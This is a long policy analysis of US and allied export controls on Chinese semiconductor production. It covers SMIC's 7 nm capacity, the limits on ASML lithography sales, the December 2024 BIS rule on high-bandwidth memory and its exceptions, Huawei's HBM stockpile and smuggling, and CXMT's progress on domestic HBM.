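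The two numbers may differ partly because one measures the factories' capacity and the other their actual output. The definition of "advanced" doesn't explain the difference, because the Nikkei article also counts 10 nm chips and still gives the lower number.

The share of SMIC's capacity needed to make a million 910Cs a year depends heavily on the yield and capacity estimates. At a 20 percent yield, the chips would take about 10,400 wafers a month, more than half of the lower capacity estimate. At a 40 percent yield, they would take 5,200, or about 12 percent of the higher estimate of 45,000.

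An April 2026 study from the American Enterprise Institute instead estimates output from the number of lithography machines. ASML shipped 129 immersion machines in 2024, and Chinese buyers took about 70 percent, or roughly 90. Running nonstop at 275 wafers an hour, one machine makes 2.4 million passes a year. The study concludes that the 90 machines could sustain "several million" 7 nm-class wafer starts, even with terrible yields. It also concludes that China's whole fleet could almost certainly print the 1.6 million logic dies that Huawei wants in 2026.

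The figure of "several million" wafers looks high. Ninety machines running nonstop would make 216 million passes a year, enough for about two million wafers at 92 to 116 passes each (the 80 steps with a dozen doubled or quadrupled). No machine runs nonstop, and a factory also needs enough etching, deposition and inspection tools. Many of the 90 machines also went to plants that, at least officially, make older kinds of chip. The conclusion about Huawei's target still holds, because 1.6 million dies take only 50,000 to 100,000 wafers at 16 to 32 good dies per wafer.

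Epoch AI's independent estimate of Huawei's 2026 production is higher, at 1.5 million Ascend accelerators, but Epoch is more sceptical about their total computing power. It expects them to provide less than 4 percent of the computing power that Nvidia ships, the equivalent of 880,000 H100s against 23 million. Even at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals, Huawei's share reaches only 6 percent.

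In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast far fewer 910Cs for 2026, between 250,000 and 300,000, because they expected Huawei to run short of memory before logic dies. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, and TrendForce instead identify SMIC's manufacturing capacity as the bottleneck. Both shortages may be real. Huawei could have enough wafers but too little memory, while smaller designers wait for wafers.

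Estimates for 2025 were just as far apart. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party cites a US government assessment that Huawei was making no more than 200,000 Ascend chips domestically that year. Patel and colleagues expected 805,000 and called the government's figure very inaccurate. Their total includes accelerators with dies from TSMC, which Huawei had obtained in violation of export controls, so the two figures partly measure different things.

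SMIC will not remain the only source of these chips. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) lists Hua Hong and several Huawei-linked firms among the companies expanding or planning advanced production. Hua Hong should reach several thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. STEEL Team and colleagues write that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong at the government's direction.

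### Immersion machines that China may still buy

The Dutch and American thresholds, 45 nm for resolution and 1.5 nm for alignment error, split ASML's immersion machines into two groups. Dry DUV machines, which have no water under the lens, cannot reach 45 nm even in theory (0.25 × 193 ÷ 1 is more than 48 nm), so the thresholds do not cover them. In October 2025, the thresholds applied to ASML's range roughly as follows:

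| ASML machines | Alignment error | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i | 1.5 nm or less | Restricted for the whole country |
| NXT:1970i and 1980i | More than 1.5 nm, up to 2.4 nm | Open to most factories, restricted for advanced ones such as SMIC's 7 nm lines |
| Dry DUV machines | Outside the thresholds | Open to most factories |

The Dutch restricted ASML's newer DUV machines, including the 2050i and 2100i, in late 2023 and extended their licensing to the older 1970i and 1980i in September 2024. A year later, the House Select Committee on the CCP found that, despite the licensing requirement, Chinese companies could still buy the older two for any factory not on a restricted list. Their orders for the 1980i had nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while their orders for the 2050i and 2100i fell to zero. The 1980i can make 7 nm chips, though with lower efficiency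 and yield.

The restriction on the 1980i therefore depends on who the buyer is and what the buyer says it will make. A plant that buys the machine to make 28 nm chips owns hardware that can make more advanced ones, and Chinese factories have been upgrading such machines after delivery. In December 2024, BIS restricted software that unlocks DUV machines for multi-patterning. The American Enterprise Institute calls this a meaningful speed bump but not enough to stop Huawei, because China has its own software industry and already has the machines.

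The rules for repairing machines already in China depend on who does the repairs. The United States requires a licence to service equipment at Chinese plants that make advanced chips, even if the equipment is years old. No US ally restricts servicing as broadly, and the Dutch mainly control parts, software and technology.

ASML has a repair centre in Beijing, which it was reportedly upgrading in 2025. In 2023 and 2024 the company applied for US licences to send items to its Chinese repair subsidiaries and to SwaySure and SiEn, two chipmakers that work with Huawei. BIS had approved none of these applications when the House Select Committee on the CCP reviewed them. But ASML can supply most parts and services from the Netherlands without applying to BIS.

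### Equipment sales and proposals to restrict them

In an 11-month investigation, the committee got sales data from the five companies that make 80 to 85 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment: ASML, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Chinese customers spent $38 billion with them in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022 and 39 percent of their combined revenue. China's share of the immersion machines ASML sold rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 45 percent in 2023 and 70 percent in 2024. The surge came while governments were tightening the rules, and buyers could see the restrictions coming. Patel and colleagues note that Japan and the Netherlands often match a new American control six months late or never, which gives Chinese factories time to order years' worth of equipment.

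Restrictions on named companies mostly changed who sold to whom. From 2022 to 2024, the three American firms cut their sales to Chinese companies already on a US restricted list by 56 percent, to $786 million. In 2024 Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion of equipment to such companies, and ASML sold $2.98 billion. (The committee did not look for illegal sales and alleges none.)

Lam Research's sales also suggest that unlisted buyers replaced listed ones. Between 2023 and 2024, its sales to companies already on a list fell by about $900 million, while its sales to all the companies that would be on a list by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The United States added several of these buyers to a list only in December 2024, after they had bought the equipment.

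SMIC could still buy a great deal of equipment after BIS put it on the Entity List in December 2020, because the presumption of denial covered only equipment "uniquely required" for chips of 10 nm and below. The committee counted 262 licence applications from two toolmakers for sales to SMIC and its affiliates through 2024. BIS approved 149 and denied 27, and the rest were pending or returned without a decision. The approvals were probably for equipment used to make older chips, but such equipment is often useful for making newer ones too. BIS had accepted in 2020 that SMIC would keep buying it.

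The committee wants to extend countrywide restrictions to older immersion machines and to all equipment for large wafers. The American Enterprise Institute makes three narrower recommendations, all addressed to Congress:

- BIS should control lithography machines by what they can measurably do, such as their aperture and alignment accuracy, instead of by the kind of chip the buyer says it will make.
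- Advanced lithography exports to China and other countries of concern should face a presumption of denial for the whole country, so that an unlisted company has no advantage.
- Washington should work with its allies to stop ASML and others from servicing DUV machines in China that can make near-frontier chips.

The first recommendation is less novel than it sounds, because the thresholds for the newest immersion machines already work this way. In practice it would mean moving the line far enough to cover the 1980i. It would relieve BIS of having to prove what a buyer intends, which is the hardest part of the present rule. It would also cost ASML sales to factories that really do make older chips. The study concedes that ASML would lose revenue, that the Dutch would object and that China would probably retaliate. (The MATCH Act would write similar restrictions into law.)

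As evidence that Chinese firms repurpose older machines, the study mentions one designed for 28 nm chips that SMIC is testing for 7 nm. But the article it cites is about a Chinese-made machine, which no export threshold covers, so the example weakens the study's argument.

### Higher costs or better substitutes

On one view, the refusal to sell EUV machines has worked as intended, by making advanced chips expensive for China and limiting their number. The comparison with TSMC's N6 process supports the point about cost, since SMIC needs quadruple patterning where TSMC uses double patterning. The effect on volume is harder to isolate. Epoch AI puts Huawei's total computing output at about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's, but lithography explains only part of that gap. The process TSMC currently uses for Nvidia has about twice the transistor density of SMIC's N+3, and the rest of the gap comes from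 chip design, die area and the number of chips Huawei can make, which also depends on memory.

Others think the refusal mainly pushed China into building substitutes that work. SMIC had its first $3 billion quarter in the spring of 2026, with its factories running at 93.7 percent of capacity. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, says the sanctions gave the company a captive market for AI chips. Revenue rose again in the third quarter, to $3.19 billion. Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, quotes industry observers who call the shift to domestic chips irreversible, regardless of US policy.

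Ma writes for the Global Times, a state newspaper, and SMIC's results prove less than Ma claims. SMIC's co-chief executive credited the third-quarter growth to power-management, specialty memory and controller chips for AI systems. SMIC can make many of these chips on older processes that hardly need EUV.

The evidence for substitution is better in chipmaking equipment. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 6 percent in 2020 to 14 percent in 2023, mostly outside lithography. A 2015 state roadmap called for Chinese immersion lithography machines by 2025, but in October 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP could find none that was commercially viable.

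N+3 is impressive engineering, but it does not show that chipmakers can do without EUV. Intel reached a similar spacing between transistor gates on its 10 nm process without EUV, so immersion machines could always make chips of this class. SMIC's process may be good enough for phones and network equipment. AI accelerators use large dies, which are more likely to contain defects, and operators need vast numbers of them, so for these chips the evidence fits the first view better. "Capped" is still too strong a word for the volume, which depends on immersion machines that China kept buying.

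SMIC's next step, N+4, will be harder than the last. STEEL Team and colleagues expect it to need wires about 35 nm apart in the third layer, which would take that layer past the limit of double patterning as well. They estimate a density of 138 million transistors per square millimetre, which would match TSMC's N5, the process Huawei was using for its flagship phone chips in 2020 before American controls cut off its access.

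## The December 2024 rule on high-bandwidth memory

A 7 nm-class logic die is of little use for AI without fast memory beside it, and until the end of 2024 most Chinese companies could legally buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) abroad. The US controls of 2022 and 2023 covered AI processors and the machines for making them, but did not restrict HBM for China as a whole. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Chinese firms bought HBM in massive volumes and that the three big foreign makers, most notably Samsung, supplied Huawei.

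On 2 December 2024, BIS issued *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which restricts exports of HBM and chipmaking equipment to China. BIS reasoned that China's own AI chips relied on imported HBM, so cutting off the memory would slow China's efforts to make accelerators. Exporters had to comply with the HBM controls from 31 December, which gave buyers four weeks to stock up.

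### The threshold

The rule added a new paragraph, 3A090.c, to the control list entry for advanced computing chips. It covers HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" of more than 2 gigabytes per second (GB/s) per square millimetre, where

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth of the stack ÷ area of the stack

The area is the stack's footprint, so adding more dies on top doesn't change it. The table applies the formula to three generations of HBM, with typical speeds and approximate footprints. (HBM2 dates from 2016, and HBM2E is a faster version of it.)

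| Generation | Bandwidth, GB/s | Footprint, mm² | Density | Footprint needed to get down to 2, mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 256 | about 92 | 2.8 | 128 |
| HBM2E | 460 | about 110 | 4.2 | 230 |
| HBM3 | 819 | about 110 | 7.4 | 410 |

Footprints differ slightly between manufacturers, but the last column shows that the differences have little effect on whether a stack is controlled. An HBM3 stack would have to be as large as one of the logic dies in Huawei's Ascend 950 to fall outside the control. BIS wrote in 2024 that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold.

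Ordinary memory falls far below the rule's threshold for bandwidth per unit area. A DDR5 module, at 51 GB/s, would have to fit into about 25 square millimetres to be controlled, but it is a circuit board about 13 centimetres long.

BIS based the threshold on bandwidth density rather than total bandwidth because a chip designer could otherwise avoid the control by using more, smaller stacks. Two stacks that each have half the bandwidth and half the area of a full-sized stack have the same density as that stack. The entry covers any DRAM above the threshold, whatever it is called and whether or not it follows the industry's HBM standards. The logic die at the bottom of an HBM stack doesn't make the stack a processor under the rule, as long as that die only handles the connection.

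The definition looks weaker for a stack inside a package, because the exporter has to calculate bandwidth density using the area of the package. On its face, this would let an HBM2E stack fall below the threshold if its package were larger than 230 square millimetres, although such a package would be awkward to build into an accelerator.

### Destinations, buyers and Korean memory

An exporter needs a licence to send controlled HBM to Macau or to any country in group D:5, the arms-embargoed countries that include China. The requirement also covers transfers within those countries, so a Chinese distributor cannot legally pass stacks on to another Chinese company without a licence. It extends to the software and technology for developing or producing HBM. (It does not cover what the regulations call deemed exports, such as showing the technology to a Chinese engineer who works in the United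 States.)

A second provision covers Chinese companies abroad. Exporters need a licence to send HBM anywhere else in the world if they know it is for a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another of these places. CSIS gives the example of Huawei, which cannot get around the control by buying through a subsidiary in Vietnam. A Vietnamese company with no Chinese parent could buy the same memory without a licence, unless another restriction applied. In this respect the HBM control is narrower than the one on finished AI chips, which already needed a licence for many more countries.

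BIS presumes denial for most licence applications. It presumes approval if neither the company receiving the memory nor its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country. A Korean company could therefore expect a licence to receive HBM at its own plant in China, where a Chinese company would probably be refused.

Controlling only American exports would have achieved little, since Micron, the American supplier, is the smallest of the three main suppliers. BIS therefore put HBM under its existing foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, which covers HBM from Samsung's and SK hynix's Korean plants because those plants use American equipment.

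The rule exempts exporters in 33 countries from some of its controls on chipmaking equipment, but the HBM provision has no such exemption, even for allies. Even if South Korea adopted an identical control, Samsung would still need an American licence to sell HBM to a Chinese buyer.

### Licence Exception HBM

An exception that BIS created in the same rule still allows some older memory to be exported to China without a licence. It applies only to stacks with a bandwidth density below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre. HBM2 qualifies but HBM2E does not, according to the figures in the table.

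CSIS, citing an analysis by Timothy Prickett Morgan of the trade publication The Next Platform, draws the line in the same place, and officials confirmed to CSIS that they meant to let HBM2 through with strict checks. But the CSIS study mistakenly puts the start of the countrywide control at 3.3. The control starts at 2, and 3.3 is the upper limit for a stack to be considered for the exception. An HBM2 exporter who fails any of the exception's conditions needs a licence, with a presumption of denial if the customer is Chinese. The limit also separates the generations only roughly, since a faster grade of HBM2, at 307 GB/s, comes out at about 3.3 and may well be too fast to qualify.

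The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or in one of a group of close partners that includes South Korea, and must not have a Chinese parent. All three big HBM makers qualify. BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* then sets these conditions for a sale to China:

- The company that designs the finished chip must buy the memory directly. Sales to distributors are excluded, as are sales to designers that other rules bar from receiving the goods, which keeps out Huawei.
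- The memory must go straight to the plant that will package it with the processor. No intermediary may receive it on the way, except a freight or customs firm hired by that plant.
- The packaging plant may not be at a facility in China that also produces advanced chips.
- The finished chip must stay below the performance limits that BIS sets for AI chips.

The steps after packaging depend on who owns the plant. A plant owned by a company from the United States, a partner country or Taiwan must confirm in writing that it packaged the memory and sent it to the right designer. Any other plant, including a Chinese-owned one, must send the finished chips back to the memory supplier, which counts the stacks in them before shipping them to the customer.

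If the count is off by more than 1 percent, the supplier has to resolve the discrepancy before it delivers the chips or sells that designer any more memory. If it can't, it must report to BIS within 60 days. On a shipment of 50,000 stacks, up to 500 could go missing without triggering these requirements. BIS expected to receive about ten reports a year.

The limit on the finished chip does most of the work. BIS measures a chip's speed as "total processing performance", which is the number of trillions of operations a second, as normally advertised, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. An H100 does almost 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

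990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

A chip with a score below 1,600 is always under the limits, and a chip with a score of 4,800 or more is always over them. Between those scores, it depends on the chip's performance density, which BIS calculates by dividing the score by the area of the logic dies. A Chinese designer can therefore use the exception to put HBM2 beside a processor with about a tenth of the speed of an H100, but not beside one that could seriously compete with the H100.

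The rule's text would allow a small AI chip that stayed under the limits and met the other conditions, so it is less strict than the ban on using the memory for AI that CSIS describes.

### Loose stacks and finished chips

The HBM control stops applying once the memory is part of a finished accelerator. Paragraph 3A090.c excludes any package that combines HBM with a logic chip and whose main function is processing. Other paragraphs of the same entry may control such a package, but based on the speed and size of its processor, not its memory.

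BIS argued that the controls on finished chips were sufficient, and that its concern was HBM sold on its own. The distinction makes sense because a Chinese company that buys a finished chip gets a processor whose performance the US government has already limited or approved. If the company buys HBM separately, it can pair it with any processor SMIC is able to make, and no export rule limits that processor's speed.

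But this distinction leaves an odd gap. A chip with a score of 2,300 and 750 square millimetres of logic would have a performance density of about 3.1, just under the 3.2 at which the control begins for a chip of that speed. Its designer could surround it with six stacks of HBM3, giving it more than 4,900 GB/s of memory bandwidth, almost 50% more than an H100. Under the December 2024 text, that chip would not need a licence as an advanced computing chip, even though a single loose stack of the same memory would need a licence. The chip could be very good at generating text, where memory bandwidth is often the limit.

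With *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS moved certain finished chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to the more lenient case-by-case review. A Chinese customer may now have a better chance of getting a US license for an accelerator that contains HBM than for the HBM alone. This is consistent with the aim of slowing China's chip industry, as long as no one removes the memory from the accelerator.

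### Tools for making HBM

If China could still import the machines to make its own memory, restricting memory exports would only delay it. The rule therefore added controls on two kinds of etching tool for through-silicon vias, the vertical wires that connect the dies in a stack.

The first kind of tool makes the holes. BIS controls it if it removes silicon at more than 7 micrometres a minute, keeps the variation in depth across the wafer to 2 percent or less, and makes holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide. At that speed, a hole 5 micrometres wide and 50 deep takes about seven minutes. A tool has to meet all three criteria, so the entry doesn't cover one that is slightly slower. BIS chose these thresholds to cover machines for high-volume production of advanced packages but not those for older products.

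After the factory has ground the wafer thin, the second kind of tool etches the back until the ends of the wires show. The controlled versions can detect when to stop and compensate for uneven grinding. Exporting either kind of tool to anywhere in China requires a licence.

Making the DRAM dies requires other machines. DRAM stores each bit as a charge in a capacitor, and as the cells shrink, the capacitors have to become narrower and deeper. BIS put a countrywide control on tools that can coat the inside of holes more than 200 times as deep as they are wide. Future three-dimensional DRAM would need these tools. BIS created a new entry, 3B993, for tools that make less extreme shapes, such as etchers that cut holes more than 30 times as deep as they are wide and less than 40 nm across. It thought these had legitimate uses in older factories, so it did not restrict them countrywide. Exporters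 need a licence to supply them to particular companies on the Entity List, or to any plant they know is making advanced chips.

That last condition made the definition of an advanced chip important, and BIS rewrote it for DRAM. The old test covered memory with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less. A factory could avoid it by arranging cells more compactly or stacking dies, neither of which changes the half-pitch. The December 2024 test used the area of a memory cell and the product's memory density, with a limit of 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre of footprint.

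Stacking now counts. An HBM2E stack with eight dies of 16 gigabits each holds 128 gigabits on about 110 square millimetres, or 1.2 per square millimetre, four times the limit. One of those dies alone would have only half the permitted density. A plant can thus become an advanced memory plant by stacking dies that would not be advanced on their own. (A note to the definition tells exporters to measure capacity in gigabytes, which would let this stack through. It is probably a slip, since the limit itself is in gigabits and BIS wrote that it wanted to capture HBM.)

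The rule covers the machines that make and expose the vias, but it has no entry for hybrid bonding tools. These tools join two dies by pressing their copper contacts directly together, without the small solder bumps otherwise used between them. Removing the bumps makes a stack thinner and allows more connections, so the method matters most for future generations with more dies. An exporter of an American bonding tool may still need a licence if it knows that the customer makes advanced memory. This requirement is much weaker than a countrywide control because it depends on what the seller knows.

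#### Exemptions for allies

The rule covers foreign tools that contain a chip made with American technology, which CSIS points out could in principle include every chipmaking tool on Earth. BIS then gave up much of that coverage by exempting exporters in 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom.

The rule does not require these 33 countries to have matching controls. BIS explained that their governments belong to international export control groups and have the power to restrict important tools themselves. Each government decides whether to use that power, so a Japanese via etcher can go from Japan to China unless the Japanese government blocks it. A separate exemption covers other countries once they put the same tools on their own control lists and review applications the same way.

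The exemption covers only exporters located in an exempt country, so a Dutch or Japanese company that ships controlled tools from a factory in Malaysia is subject to the American rule. CSIS expects this to discourage such companies from moving production abroad, and notes that ASML had threatened to leave the Netherlands earlier in 2024.

The 33 exempt countries do not include South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel. South Korea's omission matters for HBM because Korean firms make some of the deposition tools that China might buy in place of American ones. Officials told CSIS that the exemption was an incentive for Seoul to join the understanding between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. CSIS thought Seoul might prefer to stay out, since a Korean firm that refuses a Chinese order because of American law is less likely to provoke retaliation against South Korea. China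 retaliated against the United States by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in electronics and weapons (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*).

South Korea gets better terms than some of the other countries for sales to certain listed companies. BIS marked 16 entities on the Entity List with a "Footnote 5", which extends US controls to a much longer list of foreign tools. Korean exporters need a licence to sell these entities the tools in 3B993, which include the DRAM etchers, but not the other tools on that list. Exporters in Malaysia, for example, can need a licence for nearly all of them.

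### The text in force in December 2026

The HBM provisions appear unchanged from two years ago. BIS's online version of the exception, last updated in February 2025, still has the December 2024 wording. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule of 19 November, deals mainly with Chinese use of data centres abroad, and its summary includes no change to the HBM threshold, destinations or exception.

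That rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. But BIS put the requirement in a paragraph of the regulations that does not cover loose HBM, which the December 2024 rule had expressly excluded. So a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent can probably still buy HBM stacks without a licence, though it may need one for the accelerators that contain them.

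The November rule may have made Licence Exception HBM harder to use. To use it, a supplier must know that the finished chip is under BIS's performance limits. BIS presumes that certain advanced logic chips are over those limits until somebody shows otherwise. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, chipmakers and packaging firms now have fewer ways to rebut that presumption.

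In the December 2024 rule, BIS included HBM in a temporary general licence that lets foreign-owned plants in China assemble and test advanced computing goods for customers elsewhere without applying each time. As printed, the temporary licence lifts only the licence requirements in a paragraph that does not apply to HBM, which BIS almost certainly did not intend. For HBM, it expires on 31 December 2026. Unless BIS extends it, those plants will have to use the licence exception, if their memory is slow enough, or apply for individual licences with a presumption of approval.

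## Huawei's memory supply after the HBM rule

Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the December 2024 rule took effect, and Huawei has relied on that stock for its best accelerators since. The stock will probably run out in 2026. China's own HBM is only starting to replace it, and smuggled stacks now sell for thousands of dollars each. Memory seems to limit Huawei's output more than logic dies do, at least for the roughly half of this year's accelerators that use HBM.

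### The stockpile

Washington signalled the rule for nine months before issuing it, according to Grunewald and Akula, which puts the first signal around March 2024. Huawei, Baidu and several start-ups had already been buying more HBM from Samsung since the beginning of the year, according to Yang, Potkin and Freifeld (2024) in *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs*.

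| 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early in the year | Chinese firms step up their purchases from Samsung |
| Around March | First signals that Washington is planning an HBM control |
| July | The planned control becomes widely known |
| August | Reuters reports the stockpiling, and expects the rule that same month |
| 2 December | BIS issues the rule |
| 31 December | Exporters have to comply |

The delay from August to December gave buyers four more months. Gregory Allen of CSIS told a House subcommittee in April 2025 that such delays happen "again and again". He said that some agencies want a surprise attack and others want no attack, so they compromise on an attack without the surprise. Export Compliance Daily's *US Should Make Better Use of Chip Export Control Authorities* quotes him as saying that Huawei used the time to build a "multi-year stockpile".

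Samsung had spare HBM because it had failed to win orders for Western accelerators, according to Patel and colleagues. Micron had stopped selling HBM to China in 2023, and SK hynix had already sold its whole output for 2024. Most Chinese buyers wanted HBM2E, which was then two generations behind the most advanced HBM. One source told Yang and colleagues that China accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024. The buyers included Tencent and satellite manufacturers, so some of this memory probably never went into an AI accelerator.

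Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips* reports that Samsung and SK Hynix both say they stopped selling to Huawei after the US controls of 2020. It also reports that a TechInsights teardown found HBM2E from both companies in Huawei's Ascend 910C. Both reports can be true if other Chinese customers passed the memory on to Huawei, which Patel and colleagues say happened with Samsung's.

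Grunewald and Akula write that Huawei and Baidu bought 6 million stacks from Samsung before the rule, and that Chinese firms bought another 7 million in the month before compliance. Patel and colleagues also arrive at 13 million but attribute only 11.4 million to Samsung, including the 7 million, and the rest to other suppliers and routes. An Ascend 910C carries eight stacks, so:

(6 million + 7 million) ÷ 8 ≈ 1.6 million accelerators

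This is a ceiling, because some of the memory went to other companies and some finished packages don't work. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of the stacks and that 80 percent of its packages work. It also subtracts the accelerators Huawei had already made by the end of 2025, which were about 300,000 of the older 910B, with four stacks each, and 610,000 of the 910C:

- Huawei's share: 13 million × 0.8 = 10.4 million stacks
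- Used by the end of 2025: (300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) ÷ 0.8 = 7.6 million stacks
- Left for 2026: 2.8 million stacks, enough for 2.8 million ÷ 8 × 0.8 = 280,000 working 910Cs

Allen's "multi-year" estimate was therefore about right, if two years counts as multi-year. Patel and colleagues had expected the foreign memory to run out sooner, by the end of 2025.

If the figure of 7 million is correct, the stacks bought in the last month were enough for 875,000 accelerators at eight stacks each, before losses. That is more than Huawei made in all of 2025. A rule that took effect on the day BIS announced it would have prevented these sales, but not the sale of the 6 million stacks before them. The monthly figure is less certain than the total because Patel and colleagues place the 7 million stacks in the gap between announcement and compliance, but also describe Samsung's rush as lasting a quarter.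 Some of the stacks may therefore have left Korea before 2 December.

Grunewald and Akula want future controls to come with as little notice as possible, even if some allies have not yet agreed. They accept that this would lose some allied support. For HBM, the loss might have been small, since American jurisdiction already covered the Korean plants and BIS gave no ally an exemption for the memory itself. The same rule's equipment controls depended much more on allies.

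### Memory inside simple packages

The rule covers HBM stacks sold on their own, but whether a finished package needs a licence depends mainly on its processor. Since the rule took effect, some traders have attached HBM to processors too weak to need a licence. Once the packages reach China, someone removes the memory and throws the processor away.

This practice, which Grunewald and Akula call a loophole, may also violate the rule. The rule exempts packages only when their main function is processing. A package made only to carry memory arguably fails this test, so its HBM would need a licence. But BIS would have to show what the package was for, which would be difficult.

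The best-known cases involve the Taiwanese companies CoAsia Electronics, which distributes Samsung memory, and Faraday, which helps other firms design chips. Patel and colleagues allege that the two supplied non-functional chips with HBM to China. They raised the allegation privately in late January 2025 and published it later. Their public evidence is largely financial. Taiwanese companies publish their revenue every month, and sales at both firms rose sharply, then returned to normal after the exposure.

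Patel and colleagues infer that this trade stopped, though they warn that there could be other sources. The revenue figures fit that inference, but they would look the same if the trade had moved to companies that don't publish monthly figures. In February 2026, a year after the first warning, Grunewald and Akula were still asking BIS to investigate whether Taiwanese or South Korean companies had knowingly broken the rules.

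In early November 2026, The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* reported that the technique had begun to spread among smugglers. The memory came from Samsung and SK hynix, and many stacks cracked or warped along the way. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises the report. According to the report, Huawei has told some customers that its next flagship accelerator, the Ascend 960DT, will run largely on Korean memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves.

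The two manufacturers told The Information that they comply with export rules. The trade publication TechRadar, which Stan quotes, notes that the report relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes, seizures or company names. Some support comes from two people who told Reuters in October that Chinese chipmakers were increasingly looking for HBM through unofficial channels, where it could cost several times the usual price.

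A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that one unit of HBM3E costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. Huawei's current accelerator with HBM, the Ascend 950DT, uses four stacks. At the broker's price, the four stacks would cost about $16,000, while Epoch AI assumes the whole accelerator sells for about $20,000. Huawei could hardly sell many at that margin, which may be why it wants customers to bring their own memory.

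The price rise is an imperfect measure of how well the control works because memory is scarce everywhere. Grunewald and Akula cite an estimate that ordinary DRAM prices rose by 50 percent in the last quarter of 2025 alone. Still, a roughly tenfold increase suggests that smugglers are bringing in far less HBM than Chinese companies want.

Epoch AI has published one of the few estimates of how much memory is smuggled to Huawei. It treats the two Taiwanese firms' revenue above its usual level as sales of smuggled memory at $15 a gigabyte, and attributes 80 percent of that memory to Huawei. By this estimate, the memory smuggled in 2025 let Huawei keep enough of its stockpile for about 150,000 extra 910C chips, and the 2026 flow is enough for 80,000 950DT chips.

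Epoch calls this estimate highly speculative, and the assumed price is a particular problem. An HBM3E stack holds 24 or 36 gigabytes, so the Shenzhen price works out at $110 to $170 a gigabyte. The broker's price includes the smugglers' profit and the cost of broken stacks, so it should be higher than the exporter's. But if exporters have raised their own prices too, the same revenue represents less memory than Epoch estimates. The estimate could just as easily be too low, because the method misses any supplier whose revenue isn't tracked.

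Grunewald and Akula propose that BIS publish warning signs for chipmakers and packaging firms, such as an order for advanced HBM in a package that makes the memory easy to remove. They also want Congress to pay large rewards to whistleblowers, as the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would. Both measures could help BIS learn of an order before it ships, though neither would change the legal distinction between loose and packaged memory.

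### CXMT's HBM

Huawei announced "proprietary" HBM in September 2025 without naming the manufacturer. Downing found that Huawei still had not named it in late November 2026, when the company was shipping the memory. The main source is most likely CXMT, with a smaller contribution from another Chinese company, XMC.

CXMT has moved quickly. In February 2026 it was making second-generation HBM, comparable to what the Korean firms first produced in 2016, and planned to skip a generation. At the end of August, Reuters' *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports* (2026) relayed the news that it had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) followed in October with details from two people familiar with the plans:

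- CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months.
- Its yield of 20 to 30 percent compared with around 70 percent at SK hynix.
- In tests, the memory performed more like SK hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E.
- It would probably cost more than comparable foreign memory.

Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* gives 2027 as a possible date for mass production. CXMT had sent customers a revised version meant to improve the yield. The company did not comment. Samsung was already selling HBM4 by July 2026, so CXMT will be at least one generation behind when it begins mass production.

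Small failure rates compound when memory dies are stacked, so a company can be fairly good at every step and still throw away most of its stacks. Suppose a stack has eight good memory dies, and each has to bond correctly for the stack to work. If each bond succeeds 85 percent of the time, the yield is 0.85⁸, or about 27 percent. At 95.6 percent, it is about 70 percent. Real factories also lose stacks in other ways.

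#### Equipment

Patel and colleagues write that CXMT expected BIS to put it on the Entity List in 2024 and bought years' worth of tools in advance. Grunewald and Akula cite an analysis that found CXMT probably has enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027. After that, it should struggle both to expand and to develop newer generations of HBM. Its stock includes immersion DUV machines from ASML and tools from Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron.

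CXMT had plenty of ordinary DRAM capacity in September 2025, about 250,000 wafers a month, but it lacked the extra tools needed to convert those lines to HBM, especially those that make the vertical wires through the dies. According to Epoch AI, export controls cover Lam's etching tools for this job but not Tokyo Electron's. CXMT also can't get the best machines for bonding HBM3 stacks, but Patel and colleagues think this matters little because it can run older ones more slowly without much extra cost.

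CXMT also doesn't have to do every production step itself. Chinese packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu are building capacity to make the vertical wires and stack the dies, which SK hynix, Samsung and Micron do in-house. A control aimed only at CXMT would still let these companies buy the tools and do this work for CXMT.

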